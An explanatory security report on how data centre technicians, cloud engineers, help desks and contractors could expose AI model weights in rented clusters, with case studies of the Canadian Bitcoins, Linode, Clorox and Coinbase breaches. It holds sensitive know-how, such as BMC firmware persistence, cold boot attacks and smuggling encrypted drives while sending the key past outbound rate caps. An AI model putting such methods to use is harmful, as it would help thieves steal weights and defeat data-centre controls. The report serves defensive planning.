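# Data centre technicians, cloud operators and contractors as a route into rented AI clusters

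## Who can reach a rented AI cluster, and what they can take

An AI cluster is a large group of servers that work together on one job, such as training an AI model or answering its users' requests. Each server has several accelerators, which are chips suited to the arithmetic that AI models need (graphics processors, or GPUs, are the most common kind), and fast networks connect the servers. The most valuable thing in a cluster is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

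Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. They also avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For running a model that already exists, it used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

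Many developers run their models in buildings and on machines that belong to other companies. Under colocation, a developer rents space, power and cooling in another company's data centre and installs its own servers there. Under a cloud contract, the developer rents servers that the provider owns and uses them over a network. The two arrangements can be combined, since a cloud company may rent space from a colocation company. It may also leave repairs to the server manufacturer, in which case people from several firms work on one cluster and the developer employs none of them. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, call the result a three-way "trust dilemma", in which users want their data to stay private, model owners must protect their weights, and the operator must protect its machines from hostile customers.

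Operator staff are the employees and contractors of whichever company runs the building, the hardware or the cloud platform, and they hold some of the access that a thief would want. A staff member who misuses that access is the provider's insider. This is a different problem from a dishonest researcher at the AI developer, because the developer did not hire or screen the provider's staff and usually cannot dismiss them.

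### The people, by what they can do

Colocation technicians work in the data halls. Most colocation companies sell a service called "remote hands", in which the customer files a ticket and a technician swaps a failed drive, reseats a cable or presses a power button. The technician doesn't need a password to the server for this work. Field engineers from the hardware vendors come in to replace faulty parts. They bring their own laptops, tools and spares, and they know the equipment's diagnostic modes better than its owner does.

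Guards seldom touch a server, but they hold keys, issue badges and decide whether to accept a visitor's reason for entering. Building contractors, such as electricians, cooling mechanics and cleaners, work a few metres from the servers, though their jobs don't involve them. In RAND's view, a service can give attackers a way in even if it is unrelated to the sensitive system, as long as the people who provide it can enter the room. RAND gives the example of attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and put keyloggers, devices that record what someone types, on its computers.

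Site reliability engineers keep a cloud provider's systems running remotely and may never enter the data centre. To do this, they often have rights to log in to the machines that run customers' workloads, restart them, move work between them and push new software to thousands of them at once. Support desk agents have much weaker technical rights, but they can give someone else access without going near the cluster, by resetting a password, enrolling a new phone for login codes or adding a name to a visitor list.

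Technicians, cloud operators and contractors can all hide misuse of their access in ordinary work. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. It is therefore normal for a technician to have a server open and a drive in hand, or for an engineer to log in at three in the morning to fix a stalled machine. Treating every such event as suspicious would stop the cluster from working.

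### Three routes

These jobs give an attacker three routes to the cluster: physical access to the machines, administrative tools, and requests that an outsider makes to staff while posing as the customer. A control that closes one route may leave the others open.

Someone with physical access to a machine can remove parts, attach devices or read a label that should have stayed private. RAND describes two such devices: a USB drive for about $80 that types commands like a keyboard, and a USB cable for $180 with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control. Neither is certain to work in a well-run data hall, because RAND describes them for ordinary computers and an operator can disable a server's ports. Still, one visit can give an attacker lasting access, because a device left in place can act when a legitimate user later logs in. Encryption alone does not prevent this, since the legitimate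 user supplies the key.

Administrative tooling is the software a provider uses to start, repair, update and inspect its machines. Someone can misuse it without physical access to the data centre, and one command can reach a whole cluster, whereas a technician reaches one rack. On many clouds, a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into several virtual ones, runs beneath the customer's system. Whoever controls an ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines above it. Unlike a technician's hand tools, the tooling keeps logs, and some providers let the customer approve staff access in advance. The logs' usefulness depends on who reads them and whether the engineer under suspicion can edit them.

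On the third route, an outsider deceives honest staff. The outsider calls or writes posing as the customer, and a technician or support agent does what they would do for a real one. Locks and login controls have little effect here, because the technician or agent is authorised to be in the hall or the system. RAND notes that the procedures for a forgotten password or a lost security key are often more neglected, and so weaker, than the normal login. It also describes how an attacker can put staff under pressure by first breaking a service that the organisation badly needs, then counting on them to skip a safeguard in the hurry to restore it.

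### Where the weights are at each moment

A trained model is stored as a set of files. To use it, the cluster reads the files over its internal network into the servers' working memory, and then into the memory of the accelerators, which do the calculation. During training, the cluster also copies the model's weights back to storage. It frequently saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the unfinished model, so that a failure does not erase weeks of work. A cluster may therefore hold many copies of a model at once, in different states, and different people can reach each of them.

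| Where the weights are | Who can reach them by hand | Who can reach them through software | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Technicians and field engineers who replace drives | Storage administrators, and anyone with the decryption keys | Encryption with keys that the operator does not hold |
| Network | Technicians who lay and patch cables | Network engineers who can copy a switch's traffic elsewhere | Encryption in transit |
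| Server memory | Someone with special equipment at an open server | Engineers who control the hypervisor or the operating system | Confidential computing, which encrypts memory while a program uses it |
| Accelerator memory | Very few people, since the memory shares a package with the chip | Anyone who can run privileged software on the accelerator, and sometimes the next customer | Isolation between customers, and clearing the memory after each job |

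Storage looks like the easiest target for a technician, because failed drives leave the machine all the time and may still hold readable data. Large storage systems reduce the danger by spreading each file over many drives, so that one drive holds only fragments, and encryption makes even a complete set useless without the key. But RAND warns about additional copies, such as backups, a research team's local copies, and checkpoints that somebody forgot to delete. The security team may not know that these exist, and encrypting the main copy doesn't protect them.

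Some developers now train one model across several data centres, so the network deserves more attention than it used to get. Guo and Tomlinson point out that attackers can target the links between buildings and intercept the traffic. Model weights that once stayed inside one hall now cross cables and junctions where additional contractors work.

The weights are normally readable in memory because a processor has to calculate with them, and a person at the server can sometimes exploit this. RAND describes the cold boot attack, in which the attacker chills the memory chips with liquid nitrogen so that they keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, then restarts the machine with software that reads what is left. Attackers usually do this to get an encryption key. Accelerator memory is harder to attack physically because manufacturers mount it in the same package as the chip, but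 it has leaked through software. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024 that let one process on a machine extract another's private GPU memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that failing to clear that memory properly can leave data behind for the next customer.

### The small computer beside the main one

One component belongs to none of the four places and has power over most of them. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's main circuit board, with its own processor and usually its own network connection. Administrators use it to watch the temperature, cut and restore power, and find faults from a distance. In an AI data centre, Guo and Tomlinson explain, the BMCs sit on a separate management network and work independently of the server's operating system. A BMC can change firmware settings, install firmware updates and control how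 the server boots. (Firmware is the low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system.)

A dishonest engineer with BMC access can restart a server into an operating system of his choice and use it to read any unencrypted drive in the machine. He does not get the weights that were in working memory, because the restart wipes it. To get those, he can install altered firmware, let the server go back into service, and wait until the customer loads the model again. Guo and Tomlinson write that compromised firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disks.

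Outsiders can take the same path if the BMC has flaws, and researchers have found many, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that allow full remote access, and ways to move from the BMC into the main system. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware threats among the most significant that AI data centres face. They cite known vulnerabilities but describe no theft of weights through a BMC. The main defence is a hardware root of trust, a component that verifies each piece of software before the server runs it. This check should expose altered firmware, if the customer can see the result.

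### How long a theft takes

Take a model with one trillion parameters (each parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights) and store each in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time to send it is the size in bits divided by the speed of the line:

- at 10 gigabits a second, 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- at 1 gigabit a second, a little over two hours
- at 1 megabit a second, 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

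At two bytes per parameter, also a common format, all these times double.

A cap on outgoing traffic is appealing because somebody has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that takes three months, as in the last figure. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output rate in its second-highest security level, and Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways as an option for high-security sites. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea, though. Some thought it an excellent safeguard that need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to that work.

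Part of the disagreement may stem from different assumptions about what the cluster is for. A limit of one megabit a second allows roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text a second, at four bytes per token. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each person, that is enough for about 600 people at once, or fewer after the overhead of a real connection. A research team could work within that limit, but a public service with millions of users would need one so high that someone could copy out the weights in hours or days.

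Neither version of the cap stops a person who can carry a drive out of the building, because the data never passes the gateway where the cap applies. A terabyte fits on one solid-state drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, and copying it takes about 17 minutes if the drive writes one gigabyte a second. The thief needs either readable weights or encrypted drives and the key. A common encryption key has only 256 bits, which even the one-megabit line sends in well under a thousandth of a second. One accomplice could therefore carry out the encrypted drives while another with a login sends the key, and the traffic graph would show nothing unusual.

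So the cap must be combined with rules about people and objects. RAND's highest level includes data-transfer policies strict enough that even people with approved access cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. A two-person rule, under which nobody does sensitive work alone, has the same purpose.

### Theft, sabotage and resale

A person in the hall might do more than copy the weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was also the first-named author of RAND's study, lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage as separate dangers. Stealing weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may learn of the theft late or never. Modification is even harder to notice. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness, for use in wartime. The backdoor would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the company has less reason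 to spend money on prevention.

More people are in a position to sabotage a cluster than to steal data from it. An electrician or cooling mechanic with no access to the data can still halt the cluster, and encryption doesn't protect against a cut power cable. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the failure of one server can set off a cascade that stops a training run of several weeks. Since servers fail anyway, small acts of sabotage spread over time may be mistaken for ordinary faults. Some faulty chips also produce wrong results without reporting an error, which makes sabotage even harder to identify.

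Thieves who steal hardware for resale want the chips and metal rather than the model. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 investigators near Chicago recovered about $1 million of data centre equipment that had gone missing in Florida. New equipment holds no model weights. Used servers may still hold them, because their drives keep data without power, and a buyer who examines the drives may find them.

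### RAND's levels and its list of human attacks

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a system can likely withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The measures RAND sets for the data centre at each level are the most relevant to operator staff.

| Level | Attackers that the system should withstand | What RAND asks of the data centre |
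|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary data centres of cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards, a meticulous log of all access, no devices near the weights |
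| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |

RAND's threat models include insiders only from SL3 up. RAND explicitly excludes them from the SL2 threat model, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. It gives company employees as its example of insiders, and it wrote the measures for AI developers to apply to themselves. The definitions don't make clear whether "insider" also covers a technician whom the developer has never met. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level. Nevo likewise writes in a later essay that no existing facility can make full use of the most advanced AI systems while defending them against a determined effort by the most capable states.

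Behind the levels stands a list of 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Five entries bear directly on the people in and around a rented cluster:

- Bribes and cooperation. The attacker pays someone, or finds someone with a grievance or a cause and encourages it.
- Extortion. The attacker threatens the person or the family, sometimes after first luring the person into a small offence and then threatening to report it.
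- Candidate placement. The attacker trains people in advance and helps them to get hired. Since many employers look for similar candidates, one agent can suit several targets.
- Vendors with access. The attacker goes through a supplier. RAND cites the breach of the US government's personnel office, where the intruders used a credential stolen from a subcontractor.
- Direct physical access. The attacker breaks in, talks his way in, or arrives as a cleaner or a repairman with a real appointment.

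A provider's technician can fall into several of these categories at once, for example as a vendor's employee with physical access who has taken a bribe. RAND treats the categories as separate paths to the weights, so spending on software security does not make up for poor physical security or underpaid night staff who may be open to bribes.

The evidence for the list is uneven. RAND looked for a real case of each attack and found one for most, but few of the cases involve AI, and many come from espionage or banking. It interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but their views on physical access, supply chains and human recruitment varied widely. So RAND's feasibility ratings for the routes that operator staff open are among its least settled.

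RAND also observes, independently of the ratings, that a spy can recruit an employee without saying who he is or what he wants. He can offer money for trying out a new product, or invent a purpose that fits the employee's own opinions. People tend to assume that most employees would refuse to betray their employer and would report the attempt, but an employee deceived in this way may plug in a device and always believe it was a harmless favour.

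## A technician deceived by chat: the Canadian Bitcoins theft of 2013

On 1 October 2013, a technician in an Ottawa data centre unlocked a customer's server enclosure and gave a stranger access to the machines inside, apparently believing the stranger owned them. The customer was Canadian Bitcoins, a small company that bought and sold bitcoin. It kept its servers with Granite Networks, a colocation company that the Canadian telecommunications group Rogers had just bought. The servers held money rather than an AI model, but the technician was doing ordinary remote-hands work.

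The theft became public in March 2014, after the *Ottawa Citizen* obtained a transcript of the chat in which the stranger had made the request. Most other reports repeat the *Citizen*'s, so nearly everything the public knows about the conversation comes from that newspaper's reading of the transcript.

### Two hours in October

Anyone trying to enter the building in person would have met several barriers. Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists retina scanners and escorted access at all hours among Granite's security measures. VICE's *Over $100K in Bitcoin Was Stolen in a Ridiculously Low-Tech Heist* reports that James Grant, the owner of Canadian Bitcoins, told the *Citizen* that he himself needed a key card and a retina scan, then had to pass two sets of locked doors and enter a private code at a third.

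The impostor avoided all of this by using the provider's website. Canadian Bitcoins said in a statement quoted by DatacenterDynamics that the conversation began in a "sales chat tool", presumably meant for prospective customers. The impostor gave Grant's name, reported a problem with a server and asked for a restart in recovery mode, a repair setting that skips the machine's usual protections. *Bitcoin Exchange Blames Data Center Provider for $100,000 Theft* (Miller, 2014) quotes the *Citizen* as saying that the technician entered the locked enclosure, plugged in a laptop and manually gave the impostor access to the servers. Nobody asked the impostor for proof of identity during the nearly two-hour conversation.

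The impostor then emptied a wallet of 149.94 bitcoins. A bitcoin wallet stores secret keys, and anyone who has a key can spend its coins. The press put the loss at about $100,000, but VICE calculated that figure using the price on the morning it published, and bitcoin was worth far less in October. Canadian Bitcoins bore the loss itself and said that no customer lost money. CoinDesk's *Canadian Bitcoin Exchange Loses $100k in Unorthodox Attack* reported that the company had kept only part of its holdings in a hot wallet, which is a wallet on a connected server. The rest was in cold storage, in a safety deposit box that Granite's technicians could not open.

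### Where the customer and Rogers disagreed

Canadian Bitcoins blamed the provider. In a statement that HuffPost (2014) reported, it said the breach happened "without any authentication being performed" by the data centre's staff, and it asked Rogers for a full accounting. It also went to the police. According to Business Insider India's *This Has To Be The Easiest Bitcoin Heist Of All Time* (2014), Grant complained that the impostor only had to give his name and mention a server.

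Rogers told the press that the situation was unique to this customer and that its own security followed industry best practices. It said it would keep working with customers so that they "take advantage of all of our security features". Rogers may have been hinting that Canadian Bitcoins had left some optional protection unused, though it named none. In the statements the press quoted, Rogers did not dispute the main charge, that nobody checked who was asking.

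Rogers gave another explanation in an email to its customers, which Miller also quotes. It said the theft took place "during the acquisition period", before Rogers had full operational control of the building, and that it introduced its full set of security protocols once it had that control. However, Rogers (2013) had announced on 23 September, eight days before the theft, that it had completed the purchase of Granite for $6.25 million. Both claims may be true, because a company can own a building for weeks before its own managers and procedures take over. If so, customers there lacked some of Rogers's usual protections for at least eight days after it took ownership.

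Reports also differ on what Rogers offered afterwards. DatacenterDynamics reported full compensation, while Miller and CoinDesk reported a credit. The credit seems more likely, since Grant moved his servers out and was reportedly considering legal action. NewsBTC's *How a Hacker Defrauded ‘Canadian Bitcoins’ Exchange*, a weaker source, adds that he thought the credit was far too small.

The acquisition excuse is still relevant because data centres still change hands, and a sale can separate the people who take requests from the people who carry them out. In August 2025 Rogers agreed to sell nine data centres to InfraRed, an investment firm, and planned to keep selling the data centre services on InfraRed's behalf, according to Torys' *Rogers enters agreement to sell portfolio of data centres* (2025). Under this kind of arrangement, a customer may talk to one company's sales staff while another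 company's technicians control access to the equipment. Both groups then need to know which channels customers may use to request physical work, and sales chat should not be one of them.

### Linode: the same repair, reached through software

Nineteen months earlier, thieves had misused a very similar repair function at Linode, an American hosting company, without involving a technician. Linode rented out virtual servers, which customers controlled through a web page called the Linode Manager. Customers who had lost the password for root, the administrator account on a Linux system, could reset it there. According to the case study *Linode*, the reset restarted the server in single-user mode, a recovery setting that gives administrator rights.

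On 1 March 2012 an intruder got into Linode's customer support portal. Linode said eight customers were affected, all of whom had references to "bitcoin" in their accounts (statement reproduced in Dynamoo's Blog, *Linode blamed for Bitcoin theft*, 2012). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Thousands of Bitcoins stolen in a hack on Linode*, the thief used support privileges to find customers with wallets, entered their accounts, restarted their machines, changed the root passwords and took the coins.

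Zorinaq's *Linode attack enables theft of $220k so far* counts 46,653 stolen bitcoins. The trading site Bitcoinica lost 43,554, Marek Palatinus's mining pool lost 3,094, and Gavin Andresen, Bitcoin's lead programmer, lost 5. Four of the eight victims had not yet come forward, so the total may be higher.

It is less clear how the intruder got in. Threatpost reported that the attackers exploited a flaw in the support interface to steal a support representative's credentials. In an email to Palatinus, forwarded to a security mailing list (stuxnet, 2012, *linode.com hacked?*), Linode's vice president wrote only that someone had used a support interface to reach the account and that the company had restricted the compromised credentials. According to the case study, Linode has not disclosed what the flaw was.

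The software route was much more productive. At Linode, one set of credentials opened eight customers' accounts, and no employee was in a position to become suspicious, whereas the impostor in Ottawa had to hold a person's attention for two hours and reached one customer. Linode's support portal logged everything, so the company could quickly list the accounts that the intruder had touched, but the logs did not prevent the theft.

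Both sets of victims could also tell that they had been robbed, because stolen bitcoins leave the wallet. Dynamoo's Blog points out that a compromised server is much harder to notice when the attacker quietly uses it for something else. An attacker who copied model weights would likewise leave the originals in place, so nothing would appear to be missing.

### Checking a request before the technician acts

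A remote-hands service can check some tickets less strictly than others. Someone who tricks a technician into reseating a cable may cause an outage but gains little to steal. A restart in recovery mode, a console session (in which the technician works at a keyboard and screen attached to the machine) or the removal of a drive can give an attacker access to the whole server. Approving such a request amounts to granting administrator rights, so a provider should check it as strictly as a request for a new administrator account. The technician in Ottawa seems to have handled such a request as an ordinary repair.

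The simplest check is a list of named contacts that records who may ask for which kind of work on the customer's behalf. It would probably not have stopped this impostor, who used the name of the owner, the person most likely to be on the list. Names are easy to find, and intruders can also steal the lists themselves. Linode's *Update on 2015 Security Incident* (2019) confirmed that a later breach had exposed customers' contact information and email addresses. A list still helps against a stranger who claims to be a new employee, and the other checks depend on it.

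A call back to the customer's number on file would very likely have ended the Ottawa theft within minutes. If the technician had ended the conversation and rung the number in the provider's own records, Grant would have answered and said that he had asked for nothing. The provider has to place the call because a caller can fake the number shown on a phone's display. The method also works fairly well against cloned voices. Software can now imitate a person from a short recording, so a technician can no longer trust a familiar voice on an incoming call, but a cloned voice doesn't redirect calls to the real customer's number.

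An attacker can defeat a call back by changing the number on file or by taking over the number itself. Linode made the first method harder shortly after the 2012 thefts. *Password Security at Linode* (Schneier, 2012) quotes its announcement that customers would have to enter their password again before opening the pages with contact settings, and once more after about ten minutes. To take over a number, the attacker may persuade the phone company to move it to another SIM card. Rogers, which is also a mobile operator, has faced a lawsuit over a loss of this kind. The Logic's *Lawsuits involving Rogers, Coinsquare point fingers over $200K bitcoin hack* reports Rogers' answer that it never designed or intended its phone services for two-factor authentication. A data centre that relies on call backs for expensive equipment should therefore register more than one number, preferably with at least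 one that is not a mobile.

The provider can also accept requests only as tickets from the customer's logged-in account. This would have stopped the impostor too, because an anonymous visitor to a sales chat could not have opened a ticket without Grant's login. The check fails if an attacker can log in as the customer. After intrusions at Linode in 2015, an employee of PagerDuty, a Linode customer, said that the attacker had known both a user's password and the secret behind that user's two-factor codes, according to Slashdot's *Linode Resets Passwords After Credentials Leak*. Linode's systems treated the attacker's login as valid. An attacker could also get in through a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who asks.

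The value of a second approval depends on who gives it. A colleague at Granite who read the same chat would have seen the same name and might have agreed, although a supervisor with a written procedure could have asked what proof the technician had. A second person at the customer would have known whether the request came from Grant, or could have asked him in person, but small firms may have only one person with that authority. After the Linode thefts, Andresen proposed wallets that need two private keys, which the owner could keep in separate places. Someone who broke into one server would then have only one of the keys needed for a payment, and the second approval would no longer depend on anyone following a procedure.

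Video of the visit would not have stopped the theft, because it would have shown an authorised technician doing what a ticket might have asked for. A recording is useful afterwards, as the chat log was to Grant, and a customer watching live could object. But observers have to understand what they see. Robert Masse, a security consultant, told VICE that a telecommunications company once hired him to break into its data centre. He entered disguised as a worker and attached a device that connected his office to the network. A guard followed him throughout, asked what the device was for, and accepted a technical-sounding answer.

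An automatic notice might have helped more than the camera. According to Linode's *Security Investigation Retrospective*, a customer discovered an intruder in July 2015 from an email confirming a root password reset. A message to Grant at the start of the Ottawa chat might have given him most of two hours to phone the data centre.

### What a restart opens, and what encryption closes

These checks all try to prevent the wrong restart. Disk encryption and verified booting limit what an attacker gains if the restart happens anyway.

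A login password protects a server only while the server's normal operating system is running. The program that asks for the password is a file on the disk, and a recovery restart either skips that program or starts a different operating system. Akamai's *Recovering from a System Compromise*, a guide for owners of Linode servers, describes how an owner can use a rescue environment to examine the old disks and copy an entire disk to another location. Someone who obtains the same kind of restart by deception can also examine and copy the disks.

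Full-disk encryption scrambles the data on a disk, and the server needs a key after each start to read it. If only Grant had held such a key, restarting the server would not have given the technician access to any readable data. The press did not report whether Canadian Bitcoins encrypted its disks. Since the restart was enough, presumably either the disks were not encrypted or the server could unlock them automatically.

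Many servers unlock their own disks because a server that needs a person to supply the key stays down after a restart until someone enters it. In a large AI cluster, where hardware fails every day, staff would be entering keys at all hours. Operators can automate the step with a key server on the network or with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores the key inside the machine. But a server that unlocks its disk automatically may also unlock it for an attacker.

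Verified booting is meant to prevent this and usually combines two mechanisms. In the first, often called secure boot, each program checks a digital signature on the next one before running it. This blocks altered software, such as a false start-up screen that records the owner's passphrase. It may not block recovery mode, because a rescue system can be genuine software with a valid signature.

The second mechanism, measured boot, makes the disk key depend on exactly what the server has started. The TPM holds a running value, and the start-up software updates it before each new program runs:

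new value = hash(old value, hash(next program))

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and a different program gives a different one. Because each value depends on the one before it, a single change alters every value after it. The owner sets the TPM to release the disk key only when the value matches that of a normal start. A recovery restart loads different software or settings, so the value differs and the disk stays locked. This works only if the measurements include the setting that selects recovery mode. If the owner ties the key only to which signatures the machine accepts, a recovery restart can produce the same value as a normal one, and the disk opens.

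On a rented virtual server, the provider usually supplies the TPM as software. The arrangement may still stop an outsider who misuses a support tool, as at Linode, but it offers much less protection against an engineer who controls the provider's own systems.

None of this protects a server that is already running. The disk is unlocked, the key is in memory, and anyone with an administrator's session can read the files as the owner would. A technician who finds a console still logged in doesn't need to restart the server. Canadian Bitcoins could not have avoided this exposure entirely, because a hot wallet has to hold usable keys to make payments.

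A cluster that serves an AI model is in the same position, since it must keep the weights readable while it works. The weights are far bulkier than a wallet's keys, but a line of one gigabit a second could send a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, in little more than the two hours that the Ottawa chat lasted. A developer can still do what Grant did with most of his coins and keep unused finished models and checkpoints from earlier in a training run off the rented machines, or leave them there encrypted with the key held elsewhere.

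## Deceived and bribed support desks: Clorox and Coinbase

Many companies pay an outside firm to answer their support calls, and that firm's agents can reset logins and open records. Attackers have exploited this by deceiving agents and by bribing them. According to a lawsuit by the American bleach maker Clorox, a caller in 2023 asked the company's support desk for an employee's login and received it. The desk's agents, like the technician in Ottawa, apparently thought they were helping a legitimate user. In 2024 and 2025, criminals paid support agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customer records, and those agents knew the requests were not legitimate.

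### The calls to Clorox's help desk

Cognizant, a large IT services company, had run Clorox's support desk since 2013, CPO Magazine reports. Clorox employees called the desk when they could not log in. Its staff reset passwords and handled multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

Clorox says it gave Cognizant a simple procedure for resets. According to Cognitive Business News, an agent had to direct the employee to a self-service password tool or confirm the employee's user ID and manager's name. After any reset, emails had to go to the employee and the manager.

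The complaint alleges that the agents skipped all of this. According to Business Today (2025), Clorox says that a hacker called twice, impersonating the same employee each time. On the second call he complained of trouble with the VPN, the encrypted connection employees use to reach the company network from outside. The agent then reset the employee's password for Okta, a service staff use to log in to many applications at once. Clorox supplied a transcript of a call on 11 August 2023. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques".

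The attack disrupted Clorox's shipments for months and left gaps on shop shelves. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, including about $49 million for repairing its systems; most of the rest was lost revenue. It also wants punitive damages, according to The Record. Clorox sued Cognizant on 22 July 2025, according to Atkins (2025) in *Clorox's $380M Suit Says Cognizant Gave Hackers Passwords*. CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* reports that the suit is in the Superior Court for Alameda County, California. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Clorox also accuses Cognizant of prolonging the recovery by mishandling its response to the attack, Cybersecurity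 Dive reports.

Cognizant replied publicly that Clorox's own cybersecurity was inept. It said Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk tasks, which it performed as asked, and that security was not its job. Both companies' accounts date from around the time of the filing, before a court had tested either.

Cognizant's argument matters to anyone who rents a cluster, because a help desk that can reset a login is part of the company's security, whatever the contract calls it. If a cloud provider outsources its help desk, the AI developer normally has no contract with the outsourcing firm. The developer can only ask the provider which procedure the help desk agents follow and who checks that they do.

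Clorox's procedure also had weaknesses. A manager's name is often on a professional networking site, and user IDs may follow the same pattern for every employee, so a prepared caller could have learned both. The emails were the stronger part, because they went to people the caller did not control. An intruder who had taken over the employee's mailbox could delete that copy but not the manager's. But the emails were sent after the reset, so an intruder could use the account until somebody read them.

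Repeated calls make any such desk weaker than its average agent. Suppose each agent independently has a probability *p* of skipping the check, and the attacker makes *n* calls. The probability that at least one call succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If agents skip the check 2 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 calls will succeed is about 64 per cent. More training lowers the rate of skipped checks, but the attacker can compensate by calling more often. The desk can flag repeated requests for the same person. Better still, its software can keep the reset button inactive until the real user has confirmed the request through a channel already on file, so that the agent has no check to skip.

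### Scattered Spider and the official advice

Security Boulevard attributes the attack on Clorox to Scattered Spider, a loose group of hackers. In July 2025 the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom updated a joint advisory on the group, warning that its members pose as employees and persuade help desks to reset passwords and move the second login factor to a device the hackers control.

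Such calls are hard to count because support staff may not realise when an impostor has fooled them and have little reason to report the impostors they turn away.

The agencies recommend phishing-resistant authentication, such as hardware security keys, which are small devices that do not complete a login on a fake website. This protects ordinary logins well but achieves little if the help desk will enrol a new key for any convincing caller.

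### Photographs for sale at Coinbase

On 15 May 2025 Coinbase announced that criminals had recruited some of its overseas support agents with cash offers. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals wanted a list of customers they could contact while posing as Coinbase. They then demanded $20 million from the company to cover up the theft. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

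The agents copied names, addresses, phone numbers, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories. They also took some internal documents and training material. They did not obtain passwords, login codes or private keys, and could not move anyone's money. Coinbase had hidden all but the last four digits of Social Security numbers.

Those limits held, but customers still lost money because the criminals used the records from the bribed agents to pose convincingly as Coinbase staff and persuade people to transfer their own coins.

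Coinbase notified the Attorney General of Maine that 69,461 customers were affected (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). It first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, and many press reports have repeated the upper figure as the actual cost. Fortune (2025) later reported an expense of $307 million. According to its annual report, Coinbase paid $311.2 million in cash during 2025 for voluntary reimbursements and direct legal costs (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC*, 2026). Litigation and government inquiries were still going on, so the total may rise.

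At least some of the agents worked in Indore, India, for TaskUs, an outsourcing company based in Texas. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) cites a source who put such agents' wages at $500 to $700 a month. A complaint that customers' lawyers filed against TaskUs alleges that the buyers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, in which case four photographs would have earned an agent more than a month's wages.

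*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports that the same complaint alleges one agent took as many as 200 photographs on some days. At full price, that would be $40,000 a day, or nearly five years' wages even at the top of the range. The buyers may have paid less for bulk, and the figures come from lawyers who are suing. But such payments could still have made sense for the buyers, because the whole set, at one photograph per customer, would have cost about $14 million, less than they demanded from Coinbase. A thief seeking a model that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train could afford to pay one well-placed agent far more.

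### When the copying began, and when Coinbase knew

Coinbase's notice in Maine dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025, 136 days later. Other evidence casts doubt on both dates. The complaint alleges that the thefts began in September 2024 and that the agent who took 200 photographs a day helped to recruit colleagues until January. A screenshot that White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, reproduced from security researchers shows one customer's account data from 7 to 10 February 2025, which nobody could have copied in December.

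The discovery date is doubtful for another reason. TaskUs says it identified two thieves early in 2025 and reported them to Coinbase immediately, and in January it laid off 226 people who worked on Coinbase's account in Indore. Protos' *Coinbase breach over Christmas exposed 70,000 users* cites reporting by Bloomberg that Coinbase had noticed suspicious activity. Coinbase probably learned how much the criminals had when the ransom demand arrived on 11 May, but it may have known of some thefts for months by then.

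Coinbase therefore seems to have learned the full extent of the theft from the thieves, who demanded money to keep quiet. Someone who steals an AI model to use it has no reason to send such a demand.

TaskUs and the plaintiffs disagree about how far the bribery spread. TaskUs says it found only two thieves among its staff, and that the criminals who bribed them also targeted other outsourcing firms and Coinbase's own employees. The plaintiffs allege a "hub-and-spoke conspiracy" that included team leaders and operations managers, and say TaskUs could not identify everyone involved. They rely on a former employee for much of this, and TaskUs calls the allegations entirely without merit.

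The courts have not settled the matter. When a federal panel considered where to bring the customers' lawsuits together, TaskUs opposed including the case against it (JPML, *MDL 3153 Transfer Order*). In July 2026 a judge in New York dismissed some claims against TaskUs but not the whole suit, according to Perera's *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (2026).

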